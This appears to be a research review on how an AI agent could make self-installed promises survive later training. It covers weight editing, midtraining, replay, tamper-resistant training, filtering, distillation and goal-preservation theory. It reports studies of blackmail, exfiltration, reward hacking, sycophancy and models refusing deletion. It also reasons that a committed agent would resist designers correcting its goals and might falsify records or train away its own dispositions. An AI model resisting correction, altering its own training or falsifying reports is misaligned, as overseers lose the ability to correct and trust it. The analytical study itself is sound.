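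Fine-tuning often removed AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's. After 100 edits to Llama 2, a LoRA run lowered MEMIT's score by 9.7 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.4. Cheng and colleagues think AlphaEdit's precision may be the reason. It stores new facts in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so later training can overwrite them without penalty. If they are right, an agent would have to give up some durability to make a more precise edit. One weakness of this explanation is that, in the simplest form of training, a step changes a weight matrix only along the keys that the training text produces, so training on text that hardly uses those directions would hardly change them. The damage may instead come from elsewhere in the network, such as earlier layers that begin to produce a slightly different key for the same subject.

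Facts learned in pretraining are generally less fragile than edited ones. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled well and tracked 100 others that they left unedited. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, new facts, film reviews or instructions, after removing training text that shared key words with the tested facts. Editing alone reduced accuracy on the unedited facts from 100% to around 80%, and fine-tuning hardly lowered it further. Fine-tuning generally erased more of the edited facts, although how many depended on the editing method and the new data. Edits made with ROME survived best when the new data had the same form as the edits, and survived poorly after fine-tuning on the other tasks.

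Before training on new data, the model gave the edited facts probabilities above 99%, compared with around 60% for untouched facts. For example, Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to say that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5. The probability of "Apple" was 99.2% after the edit, but fell to 29.7% after less than half a pass through the new data and to 4.9% after a little more than one pass. So an agent that tested its promise right after the edit and found near certainty would have learned little about whether the promise would last.

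The model's answer changed to "Intel" rather than back to "Microsoft", and most of the lost edits ended the same way, with a related word that was neither the old answer nor the new one. Cheng and colleagues saw this too. After one model lost an edit that had moved an artist's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, it answered "London". If an agent edited its weights to keep a promise and the edit wore away like this, the agent might be left with a disposition that neither it nor its partner had wanted, such as paying the wrong person.

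Freezing layers helped edits survive fine-tuning in Wen and Zhang's experiments. When they edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, the edited facts lasted as well as the untouched ones. They also edited layer 10 and fine-tuned five layers at a time. Those edits degraded most when the five layers were centred on layer 10.

Cheng and colleagues found the opposite. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, the success score was 100% before fine-tuning and 90.6% after they fine-tuned all the layers. It fell to 57.8% when they fine-tuned only the edited layers, and to 60.3% when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers. They think this is because each layer has to change more when fewer layers are fine-tuned.

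The two results may be compatible. In Wen and Zhang's most successful runs, everything up to and well beyond the edited layer stayed frozen, so the subject's key could not change. Cheng and colleagues trained the layers before and after the edited layers, including those that produce the key. They also made many edits across several layers, whereas Wen and Zhang made one edit in a single layer. Freezing the edited layer and all those before it would preserve an edit better than freezing the edited layer alone. Wen and Zhang warn that freezing slows later learning, and that an agent with many edits could run out of layers to train.

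### From facts to promises

Some of this fragility may be specific to false facts. Nearly every test edit contradicts something the model learned in pretraining, and Slocum's results suggest that a change is shallower the more it contradicts. A promise to pay Alice doesn't contradict pretrained facts, so an edit that instills it may be less fragile. Wen and Zhang think pretrained facts last because the training data states them in many different wordings, while an edit usually enforces one. An agent could vary the wording of its own edits, although that would make editing more like training.

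In other respects a promise should be harder to edit than a fact. When editing a fact, the subject's name can serve as a key, and a single word shows whether the edit worked. With a promise, the model must recognise the conditions however someone describes them, and keeping it may take a long series of actions. GPT-2 XL's low scores for reworded actions are a reason to expect trouble with rewording, though that model is small and old. Fan's model changed its own behaviour with a direct edit, but that edit had no conditions to recognise.

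Removing a disposition by editing also looks difficult. Nadaf tried three kinds of weight edit on models that were already broadly misaligned, and none removed the disposition. After the most targeted edit, the misaligned behaviour reappeared as easily as before, and about 97% of the internal signal behind it had formed again in the directions the edit had cleared. An agent that promised to give up a habit could therefore make such an edit in good faith and still have the habit.

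One advantage of edits over training is that they can leave a recognisable mark. ROME adds a column of numbers multiplied by a row to a layer's weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this structure can be used to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact involved. A partner with access to the weights could therefore partly check an announced edit without seeing the code that made it, but anyone who wanted to undo the edit could also use the mark to locate it.

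## Which ways of installing a disposition last longest?

Later training can erase both fine-tuned dispositions and direct edits. In most experiments so far, though, researchers made the change late in a model's training and did little to protect it afterwards. A disposition might last longer if the model learned it earlier, if later training kept reinforcing it, or if the weights were harder to retrain. An agent that has already finished its training can't use some of these methods, so it matters both how well each method works and when it can be used.

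### Documents before examples

Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and final fine-tuning, and it often uses documents written for the purpose. In May 2026 Chloe Li and colleagues introduced Model-Spec Midtraining. They train a model first on synthetic documents about its specification, a text that sets out how it should think and behave, and then on sample answers that follow the specification.

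De la Fuente and Conmy tested how long the result lasts in Qwen3-32B, using a specification built around the philosophical idea of impermanence. A model that accepts impermanence should be less inclined to do harm out of self-interest, so the test consists of fictional scenarios in which self-interest might lead the model to commit murder or secretly move data out of a system (exfiltration). The original model misbehaves in 40% to 46% of cases, averaged over the two behaviors.

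Li's team had released one version trained on sample answers alone and another that had read the documents first. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned both on harmless general instructions, with answers that Qwen3-32B itself had written, and measured the misbehaviour rate at intervals. Let *a* be the rate before this extra training, *r* the rate at some later point and *b* the original model's rate. The share of the trained effect that has disappeared is

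(*r* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

If *a* is 10%, *b* is 40% and *r* is 25%, half the effect is gone. At its worst point, the version trained on answers alone had lost 88% of the effect, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. Suppose an agent would always keep a promise to Alice with the disposition intact and never without it. If the disposition eroded by the same amounts, the agent would keep the promise 12% of the time if trained on answers alone and 61% if midtrained, just above the 60% Alice needs.

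The difference is large, but it comes from a single run of each version. The midtrained version also received more total training on the specification, so its durability may come from the extra training rather than from the documents. The harmless training may also have undone more of the change than such training usually does, because its answers came from Qwen3-32B and could have taught the changed model to write as it did before the change.

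Despite the name "midtraining", Li's team gave Qwen3-32B the documents when the model could already follow instructions and reason step by step. An agent could do the same to itself by writing documents about its promise and training on them before training on examples of keeping that promise.

### Meeting the material during pretraining

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested earlier learning in a more controlled way by pretraining the models themselves. Most of their models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens of web text. In one series, they then trained the models on texts about music until the models stopped improving, and finally on chemistry. For some of the models, they had also included part or all of the music text in the pretraining data.

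Just before the chemistry training, all the models predicted music text about equally well. Afterwards, the models pretrained on more music text had forgotten less. A test right after the music stage would have missed this difference, so an agent that compared two ways of installing a promise by testing itself immediately could easily pick the less durable one.

The models with early exposure had seen more music text overall, so Feng and colleagues ran a second series in which every model saw each text exactly once. Moving some of the music text into pretraining made the models worse at music at first but better at it after training on chemistry. The researchers conclude that it is best to divide the material between the two stages. They found similar benefits when they trained models on instruction following instead of music, and in models with a billion weights.

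Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer network, in which the strength of each feature is a product *uv* of one number from each layer. Training changes *u* in proportion to *v*, and *v* in proportion to *u*. If both are zero, neither can change, so a feature that is absent after pretraining stays absent. The network then has to learn about music by changing features it already uses for other subjects, and chemistry training reverses those changes. If pretraining included some music, the network has separate features for it. Chemistry text doesn't activate those features, so chemistry training doesn't change them.

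A little exposure during pretraining can be enough for a network to learn a feature. For example, if a feature has strength 20 in the music data and music makes up 2% of the pretraining mixture, its effective strength is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. If learning starts above 0.3, the network learns the feature.

On this account, the safest place for a disposition is in features that later text doesn't use. Cheng and colleagues suspected the opposite when they tried to explain why AlphaEdit's edits were fragile. Feng and colleagues' theory somewhat supports the other explanation, that the edits failed because the parts of the network feeding into them had changed. But real networks are not linear and few of their features are exactly zero, so the theory is only a guide. The experiments also measured how well models predicted text, which is quite different from whether they keep commitments.

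An agent can't repeat its own pretraining. Its developer could include the promise in a successor's pretraining, but this would take months of planning and a partner willing to wait.

### Whether later training agrees with the disposition

Companies have tested whether early training on values survives the rest of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The combination reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

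Four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents, then went through further reinforcement learning to test whether the benefit lasted. The three trained on the documents stayed ahead of the fourth throughout. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The result therefore shows that the effect survives compatible training, but not whether it would survive unrelated or opposing training.

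OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to that case. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well-behaved actions. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs misbehaving, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

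On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies still ranked in the expected order, although the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good behaviour did no better overall than the copy that had read about misbehaviour, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models had to act over many steps, the three did not differ significantly. The documents' effect may never have reached these situations, in which case the problem was precision more than durability, though the result for Alice would be the same.

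In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared two kinds of later training. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals, then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpful answers from Dolly and another on 5,000 programming examples. The table gives scores on a test of moral reasoning about animals.

| Later training | English questions | Questions in other languages |
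|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Helpful answers | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Programming | 65.2% | 48.6% |

The small rise in English after training on programming could be chance, but the fall after helpfulness training is too large to be. Seawell and colleagues suggest that programming makes little use of the representations involved in compassion, whereas general helpfulness competes for them. A promise might likewise survive many updates on programming but fade after one on helpfulness.

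Reinforcement learning did more damage with fewer examples. The midtrained model scored about 44% on the full set of questions in all languages. Training for helpfulness lowered the score to 15.4%, and even training for programming lowered it to 30.3%. The two runs also used different automatic graders to supply the rewards, which makes the gap between them harder to interpret.

Seawell and colleagues infer that midtraining encodes values deeply. Their experiment can't establish that, because it has no version of the model that learned compassion through ordinary fine-tuning. Programming training also raised the model's English score on a broader test of moral reasoning from 58.0% to 71.9%, so it may have improved the model's answers in general and hidden some loss of compassion.

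### Keeping old lessons in later training

An operator that can't choose the content of later training can still use replay, which means mixing in earlier or self-written examples so that the model keeps what it learned before. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studied the effect of replay on very small networks that choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct.

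The networks faced 144 situations that differed in how much was at stake on each side. In the first phase, rewards reflected human judgment, and in 60 situations humans never rewarded breaking the rule. In the second phase, called the sandbox, only finishing the task brought a reward. Each situation came up about 139 times in the first phase and 21 times in the second.

It helps to begin with an ideal learner that simply counts. If it starts with no preference, then meets a situation *n* times with human rewards against breaking the rule and *m* times in the sandbox, its probability of breaking the rule is

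(*m* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 2)

With *n* = 139, this is 0.7% before the sandbox and about 14% after 21 sandbox meetings. The learner reaches an even chance after 139 sandbox meetings, but its first violation typically comes much sooner, after about √(2*n* ln 2) = 14 meetings. Four times as much human training would quadruple the time to an even chance but only double the time to the first violation, which is the time that matters for a promise that a single lapse would break.

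Brennan and colleagues trained one kind of network to predict which action would be rewarded and another to repeat actions that had been rewarded. They trained each kind either on its newest experience alone or on samples from its entire history, which they call full replay. The table shows how often the networks broke the rule in the 60 situations.

| Network | Without replay | With full replay |
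|---|---|---|
| Predicts the rewarded action | Over 97% after 3.5 sandbox meetings | 12% after 21 |
| Repeats its own rewarded actions | 100% after 10 | Still 0% after 21 |

Replay prevented the collapse in both kinds of network, although it didn't fully protect the first. It worked mostly because the networks sampled from their whole history, so they kept training on records from the human phase. Even at the end of the sandbox phase, those made up 139 of every 160 records about a situation.

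Replay also preserves bad lessons. When the sandbox came first, with only 14 meetings per situation, the predicting network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of human feedback. Without replay, the network fell below 10% within about 30 rounds. An agent that used full replay to protect a badly chosen promise would have the same difficulty correcting it. These networks are far simpler than language models, though, and Brennan and colleagues have only proposed the corresponding experiment on language models.

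De la Fuente and Conmy did use replay in a language model, but to preserve the model's reasoning. Training Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude Opus had installed the impermanence philosophy but lowered the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from about 70% to 48%. When they mixed 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to general instructions with the 9,963 examples of the philosophy from the start of training, accuracy recovered to 68.7%, and the model misbehaved in only 4.0% of the murder and exfiltration scenarios.

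Training on Qwen's own answers afterwards also restored its accuracy, but misbehaviour returned to 41%, close to the original model's rate. The paper gives two murder rates for this version, 48% and 35%, but by either figure most of the effect was gone. The two versions came from separate training runs, so the exact gap between them is uncertain. Still, if an agent installed a promise, became worse at science and then retrained on its own earlier answers to fix this, it might also remove the promise. It would do better to include those answers when first installing the promise.

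### Training a model to agree with itself

Training a model on examples it wrote itself can also strengthen a disposition. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across repeated attempts, different formats or altered prompts, without anyone supplying the right answer. In one version, the model answers a question three times and trains on its most confident answer. In another, it trains to answer a question containing a misleading hint as it would without the hint.

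In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to 108 model organisms with 7 to 70 billion weights. In the main comparison, the training weakened emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63%. But it weakened sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually strengthened it. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' arithmetic even when it was wrong. On average, one method acting on the network's internal signals lowered reward hacking by 55 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 19.

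The researchers think the results differ because sycophancy is more uniform than reward hacking. Sycophantic answers follow one pattern of praise and agreement, which a model reinforces as it learns to agree with itself, while reward hacking takes many forms. Consistency training might therefore strengthen a promise that an agent already keeps in much the same way everywhere, and weaken one that it keeps only under certain wordings. Huang's theory is a reason for caution, because it predicts that uniform behaviour weakens faster when later training opposes it.

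In control experiments, Africa and Mani trained models on a single self-written answer per question, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking still fell by 7 points, but sycophancy hardly changed. Training on self-written text alone seems to weaken some traits, while selecting or revising that text seems to strengthen sycophancy. Sycophancy also grew mainly in models that had only been pretrained. It rose by 19.8 points in pretrained Llama models and was unchanged on average in the versions that Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

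Africa and Mani measured how strong each fault was immediately after consistency training. Despite the word "entrench" in the title, they didn't test whether a strengthened fault was harder to remove. Feng's music experiment shows that a disposition's strength and its resistance to removal can be very different.

### Training against simulated retraining

Replay and careful timing help a disposition survive careless updates, but someone who wants to remove it can leave out the replayed examples. Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect against such deliberate removal. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, one of the defences that Hossain and colleagues later compared.

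TAR places one optimization inside another. In the inner one, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would. In the outer one, it changes the original weights so that the copy will still be safe after the attack. It repeats this with many simulated attackers and tries to make the following total as small as possible:

*λ*₁ · average of *L*ₛ(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ · *L*ᵣ(*θ*)

*θ* stands for the original weights and attack(*θ*) for the weights after a simulated attack. *L*ₛ is high if the attacked copy is unsafe, and *L*ᵣ is high if the original has lost ordinary abilities. The two *λ*s set how much each term counts.

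Suppose, as a simplification, that a safeguard works whenever one number is above 0, and that a typical attack lowers that number by 3. Ordinary safety training might stop at 1, since the safeguard already works there. TAR measures the number after the attack, which is now −2, and keeps raising the starting value until it is above 3. Because a real model has billions of weights, TAR can also search for settings from which the attack lowers the number by less.

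Working out exactly how each starting weight affects the result of a long attack may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack's changes to the weights as a fixed addition. It calculates which adjustment would make the attacked copy safer and applies that adjustment to the original model.

The researchers also had to choose *L*ₛ carefully. When they rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply during the first few attack steps and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word. This eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout its run.

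Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* used several case studies to warn against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. A review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, notes that each such method has trained against only a narrow class of attacks. It adds that the defences that hold out tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. Hossain found the same when testing TAR.

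An agent could in principle use the same procedure on a promise by simulating a future self that tries to train the promise away. The agent would have to anticipate the methods its future self might use, and the future self would know which ones the agent had anticipated.

### Knowledge that was never there

Data filtering keeps material out of pretraining, so the model has nothing to unlearn later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material about biological threats. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject.

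Filtering has two limits that matter for commitment. First, a model without the knowledge could still answer questions when its prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. An agent that had never learned a trading partner's secret could similarly use it once somebody supplied it. Second, Casper and colleagues find that filtering gives lasting protection for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple propensities such as toxicity or refusal, probably because a model needs a lot of material to learn a science and only a few examples to pick up a propensity. Keeping a promise looks more like a propensity, so filtering may not secure it for long.

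Even thousands of steps may be a weak barrier. Casper and colleagues point out that such retraining might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of the 10,000 steps used in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, if an agent could gain $1 million by breaking a promise, its disposition to keep it would have to withstand about 50 million steps before retraining cost as much as the agent stood to gain.

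Each step costs more for larger models. If the price per step were a hundred times as high and the number of steps stayed at 10,000, removal would cost $20,000, enough to protect a moderately valuable promise. But the essay's author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size. Whoever retrains the agent also needs suitable data, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

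### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation trains one network (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). It offers some of the benefits of filtering without having to sort the original data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues made unlearning more robust by distilling into a student that started from random weights.

The teacher's weights may still contain what it needs for the unwanted ability, but the student never sees those weights. It sees only the teacher's outputs, and an ability that never affects the outputs gives the student nothing to imitate. Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure makes this precise. Let *Y* be the fact that the teacher was supposed to forget. If the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, a standard result of information theory says that

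*I*(student's weights; *Y*) ≤ *I*(teacher's outputs; *Y*)

where *I* again measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the outputs would have been the same whatever *Y* was, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. The fact is then absent from the student by the strictest definition, even if it remains in the teacher.

This works only if the outputs are free of traces, which can be as hard to notice as the liking for owls in Vo's number sequences, though those models all had the same starting weights.

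Lee and colleagues studied only the removal of abilities, so the inequality doesn't show how firmly a student would keep a promise that its teacher had added. The student may keep it well, because it would learn the promise alongside everything else from the start, as in Feng's experiments, and would have no older behaviour to return to, but this is a guess.

### What is still possible late in an agent's life

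Document training is the most promising method an agent could apply to its existing weights. It could write documents about the promise and the reasons for it, train on them, and then train on varied examples mixed with its own answers to ordinary questions. It could also add practice in recovering from bad starts, as PEARL does. These steps need only standard training tools.

Installing a disposition may take only a modest amount of data. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI passed up a chance to misbehave. This lowered misconduct in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They then found that 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas achieved as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, and improved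 behaviour in a wider range of tests. These figures describe the immediate effect, so an agent would still have to find out how long a promise installed this way lasted.

Replay depends on everyone who trains the agent later. An operator who agrees can include examples of the promise in every future update, and a partner with access to the training data could check that they are there. This would protect against wash-out, but the partner would have to rely on the operator's word as well as the agent's.

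Early exposure and data filtering both change pretraining, so an agent can use them only on a successor. Distillation also produces a successor, and an agent with enough computing power could begin it at any time. Distillation is the most thorough of these methods for an agent that has promised to give up an ability, and by far the most expensive for a large model. The new network would have to take over the agent's work, and the partner would need assurance that nobody could restore the old one.

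Of these methods, only tamper-resistant training is designed to make it harder to deliberately remove a disposition from an existing network. An agent could try it late, though this might damage its other abilities. It doesn't affect saved copies of the old model, so the cost *c* of undoing the change stays close to zero for anyone who has one.

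## Would the changed agent go back on its change?

Few of the methods that make a disposition last would stop an agent determined to get rid of it. But the changed agent decides whether to remove the disposition, and it may not want to. If the change has made it care about paying Alice, it gains nothing by breaking its promise, so it has no reason to undo the change even if doing so would take no effort.

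### Why a new goal might protect itself

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, the agent would spend its future destroying what it now values, so it has a strong reason to resist the change.

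Before an agent makes a commitment, this argument gives it a reason to leave its goals alone. Omohundro allows a few exceptions, including commitment itself, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent might add to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and show others the new function to deter them. After the change, the same argument gives the agent a reason to keep the new function, because it now wants to retaliate and restoring its old goals would make retaliation less likely.

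The protection has limits even in theory. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of the argument, describes agents that would accept new goals because the alternative is worse. A very poor system might take money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. Someone who dislikes a promise could therefore bargain with the changed agent. Even an agent that cared only about keeping its promises might give up one of them if a rival threatened to delete it, because deletion would prevent it from keeping any of them.

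Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object to the argument itself. They argue that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, even though keeping a goal normally helps to achieve it. Rationality requires an agent to take the steps needed to achieve the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never has the goal and fails to pursue it at the same time.

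But Alice only needs to predict what the agent will do, so it doesn't have to be rational in every sense. If it compares its options by its present goals, the option of restoring its old goals will score badly. Whether an agent compares its options this way depends on how it works.

### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a formal model. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function that it will use at the next step. They define three kinds of agent:

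- A **hedonistic** agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its modified self will act differently.

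A realistic agent gives an action *a*, combined with a new policy *π*′, the value

*Q*(*a*, *π*′) = E[*u* + *γV*(*π*′)]

Here E is the expected value, and *u* is the immediate result, scored by the present utility function. *V*(*π*′) is the value of everything that follows under *π*′, also scored by the present function. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less.

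Suppose that in the game with Alice, she has already played Nice, so the AGI has its 10 points. Paying her would lose it 3 points, but its changed utility function subtracts 5 for a broken promise. It can keep the changed function and pay, or restore the old function, after which it would refuse to pay.

| Agent | Value of keeping the change | Value of restoring the old goals | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
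| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Restores them |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Either |
| Realistic | 7 | 5 | Keeps the change |

The hedonistic agent gives restoration a value of 10 because the old function has no penalty for a broken promise. It could do better still by adopting a function that gives every outcome the highest possible score, which Everitt and colleagues prove is always an optimal choice for such an agent. The ignorant agent expects to pay Alice either way, so it sees no difference and might restore its old goals by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its restored self would refuse to pay, which it counts as a broken promise.

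A realistic agent chooses by its present utility function because that function describes the only preferences it has at the time. It uses its future preferences only to predict what its future self will do, as it would use another agent's preferences. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do equally well by its original utility function, so only the realistic agent has a reason to keep the change.

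The proof assumes that the world responds the same way whatever the agent does to itself. This doesn't hold at the start of the game, since Alice plays Nice only because the AGI has changed. The theorem therefore can't explain why an agent would make a commitment, but it can explain why the agent would keep one after Alice has moved, as long as nobody else rewards or punishes it for changing back. The proof also doesn't cover changes that someone else makes to the agent, as an operator with a saved copy could.

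The result covers only situations that the agent reaches through its own choices, so a later version might behave badly if an operator put it in a situation it would never have chosen. An agent that protects its goal may also tamper with its evidence. If the changed AGI cares about what its payment records show, it might falsify them and leave Alice unpaid.

A realistic agent would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in its goals. That resistance would reassure Alice, but it might be a good reason for an operator not to allow the commitment.

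### How small errors can grow

Everitt's result requires an agent that always finds the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent is slightly careless. Their *ε*-optimizer makes choices whose expected value is at most *ε* below the best available. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, the expected loss of future value, measured from step *t*, can be as large as about

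min(*ε*/*γ*ᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − *γ*))

The first term grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss of *δ* at step *t* counts for only *γ*ᵗ⁻¹*δ* at the start, so the agent may accept it if this discounted loss is at most *ε*. The second term is the most an agent can lose, which is all the value still to come.

Suppose an agent has promised Alice a payment every day, and its changed utility function gives it 1 point for each day it pays and 0 for each day it doesn't. Let the discount factor *γ* be 0.9 and the tolerance *ε* be 0.1. Paying forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. Each day's version of the agent chooses the next day's version, so one possible chain of versions pays through day 44 and never pays again. On day 1, the missing payments are worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097 points. This is within the agent's tolerance, so it may start the chain, even though the loss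 will be the full 10 points when measured on day 45.

The bound rises from 0.1 on day 1 to 0.29 on day 11, 1.0 on day 23 and 10 on day 45. In this model, an equally careless agent that cannot modify itself stays within 0.1 of the best possible result every day. The self-modifying agent can do worse because its first version can hand its duties to later versions that care less and less about them.

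A mistaken goal or a mistaken picture of the world doesn't compound in this way. If a perfect optimizer's utility function is wrong by at most *ε* at each step, its loss never exceeds 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*). With *ε* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.9, the bound is 0.2 on both day 1 and day 1,000. The agent keeps choosing what is best by its own slightly wrong standard, so it never adopts a successor that it considers worse.

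Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that many careless agents would do better. The danger comes later for more patient agents. With *γ* = 0.99 and the same *ε*, the bound rules out a total loss before day 689. A duty that runs for years is still more exposed than a payment due next week. Their model assumes that the agent can choose its next version exactly, but an agent that fine-tunes a neural network can't, and each update may change more than the agent intended.

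### When the promise is only part of the agent

In all these models, the agent has one utility function, and a modification replaces it completely. Fine-tuning a network doesn't work like that. It might strengthen the tendency to keep a promise without removing the aim that makes breaking it attractive. The new tendency might also depend on context, as the boxed answers in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment did, or it might conflict with everything else the agent does.

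An agent might train itself to share its trading profits with Alice, using only examples of conversations with partners about contracts and payments. It would then reliably pay in such conversations. But its operator might later ask it to plan its own next training run so that it earns more, with instructions that contain only file names, test scores and a budget. Nothing in them would bring Alice to mind, so the new disposition could stay inactive throughout the planning. The agent would then follow its old aim of making as much money as possible. It would notice that sharing profits lowers its score and add examples that train the habit away.

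The argument that an agent will protect its goals therefore holds only if the disposition is active when the agent makes decisions about its own training. If it isn't, only the effort and expense of undoing the change deter the agent from doing so. A lapse in these decisions is also worse than an ordinary lapse, because a single training run can undo every promise that depends on the disposition.

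Suppose the disposition is active in 95% of the agent's dealings with Alice and in 95% of its decisions about its own training, and that whenever it lapses in a training decision, the agent follows its old aim and removes it. If the agent makes ten training decisions before a payment is due and the lapses are independent, the disposition survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It must also be active when the payment is due, which lowers the overall probability to 57%, just below the 60% that Alice needs. If the disposition were active in only half of the training decisions, the agent would almost certainly remove it before the payment was due.

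An agent could guard against this by including decisions about its own training among its examples. It might also train itself to see the promise as part of what it is. Hao and Ho (2026) tested something close to this in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers to what "I" refers to, including the model's weights, its current goal and its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

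The researchers then described a maintainer who wanted to permanently replace one of these things without affecting the quality of the model's work. Models that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the untrained models to refuse to have them deleted and replaced. The increase was 24 points for preferences and only 8 for goals. In most cases the models became more willing to give up things they didn't identify with, so the training redirected their resistance more than it increased it.

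This might help a promise survive, but the training isn't very precise. The dialogues told each model that it was its preferences, whatever those were, so an agent trained this way might defend its old aim as firmly as its promise. An agent that identified with its weights would protect both the aim and the promise, and might also refuse harmless updates. The models in this experiment only picked from listed options in invented scenarios, but in other experiments some models have acted to protect their existing preferences from training.

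### What happens to values that agents can rewrite

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) let agents revise values that someone else had given them. The agents used Claude Opus 5 to improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. At the start of each session, the agent read an instruction file with a short statement of values, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. For example, "openness" favoured bold changes, while "conservation" favoured proven methods. The study tested four sets of values and two controls, one with irrelevant text of similar length and one with no values.

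In the main experiment, the software restored the original statement before every session. In a follow-up, the agents could edit the statement and keep their edits for later sessions. The follow-up used one programming-contest problem, with ten runs per group. The table shows the average final scores.

| Values | Fixed | Agent may revise them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
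| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 60,383 points to 20,391, about a third of its original size. Only the changes in openness and conservation were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. The revised statements mostly became highly specific to the task and grew to several times their original length.

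This result is consistent with goal preservation, even though the agents were free to protect their values and let them lose much of their effect. The values were advice about how to write a program, and the agents also had the goal of a high score, so Omohundro would expect them to rewrite the advice to serve that goal. The values were also text in a file, while the weights stayed the same throughout. The result is still a warning about partial changes, because a newly added value may not last if the agent treats it as a means to something it cares about more.

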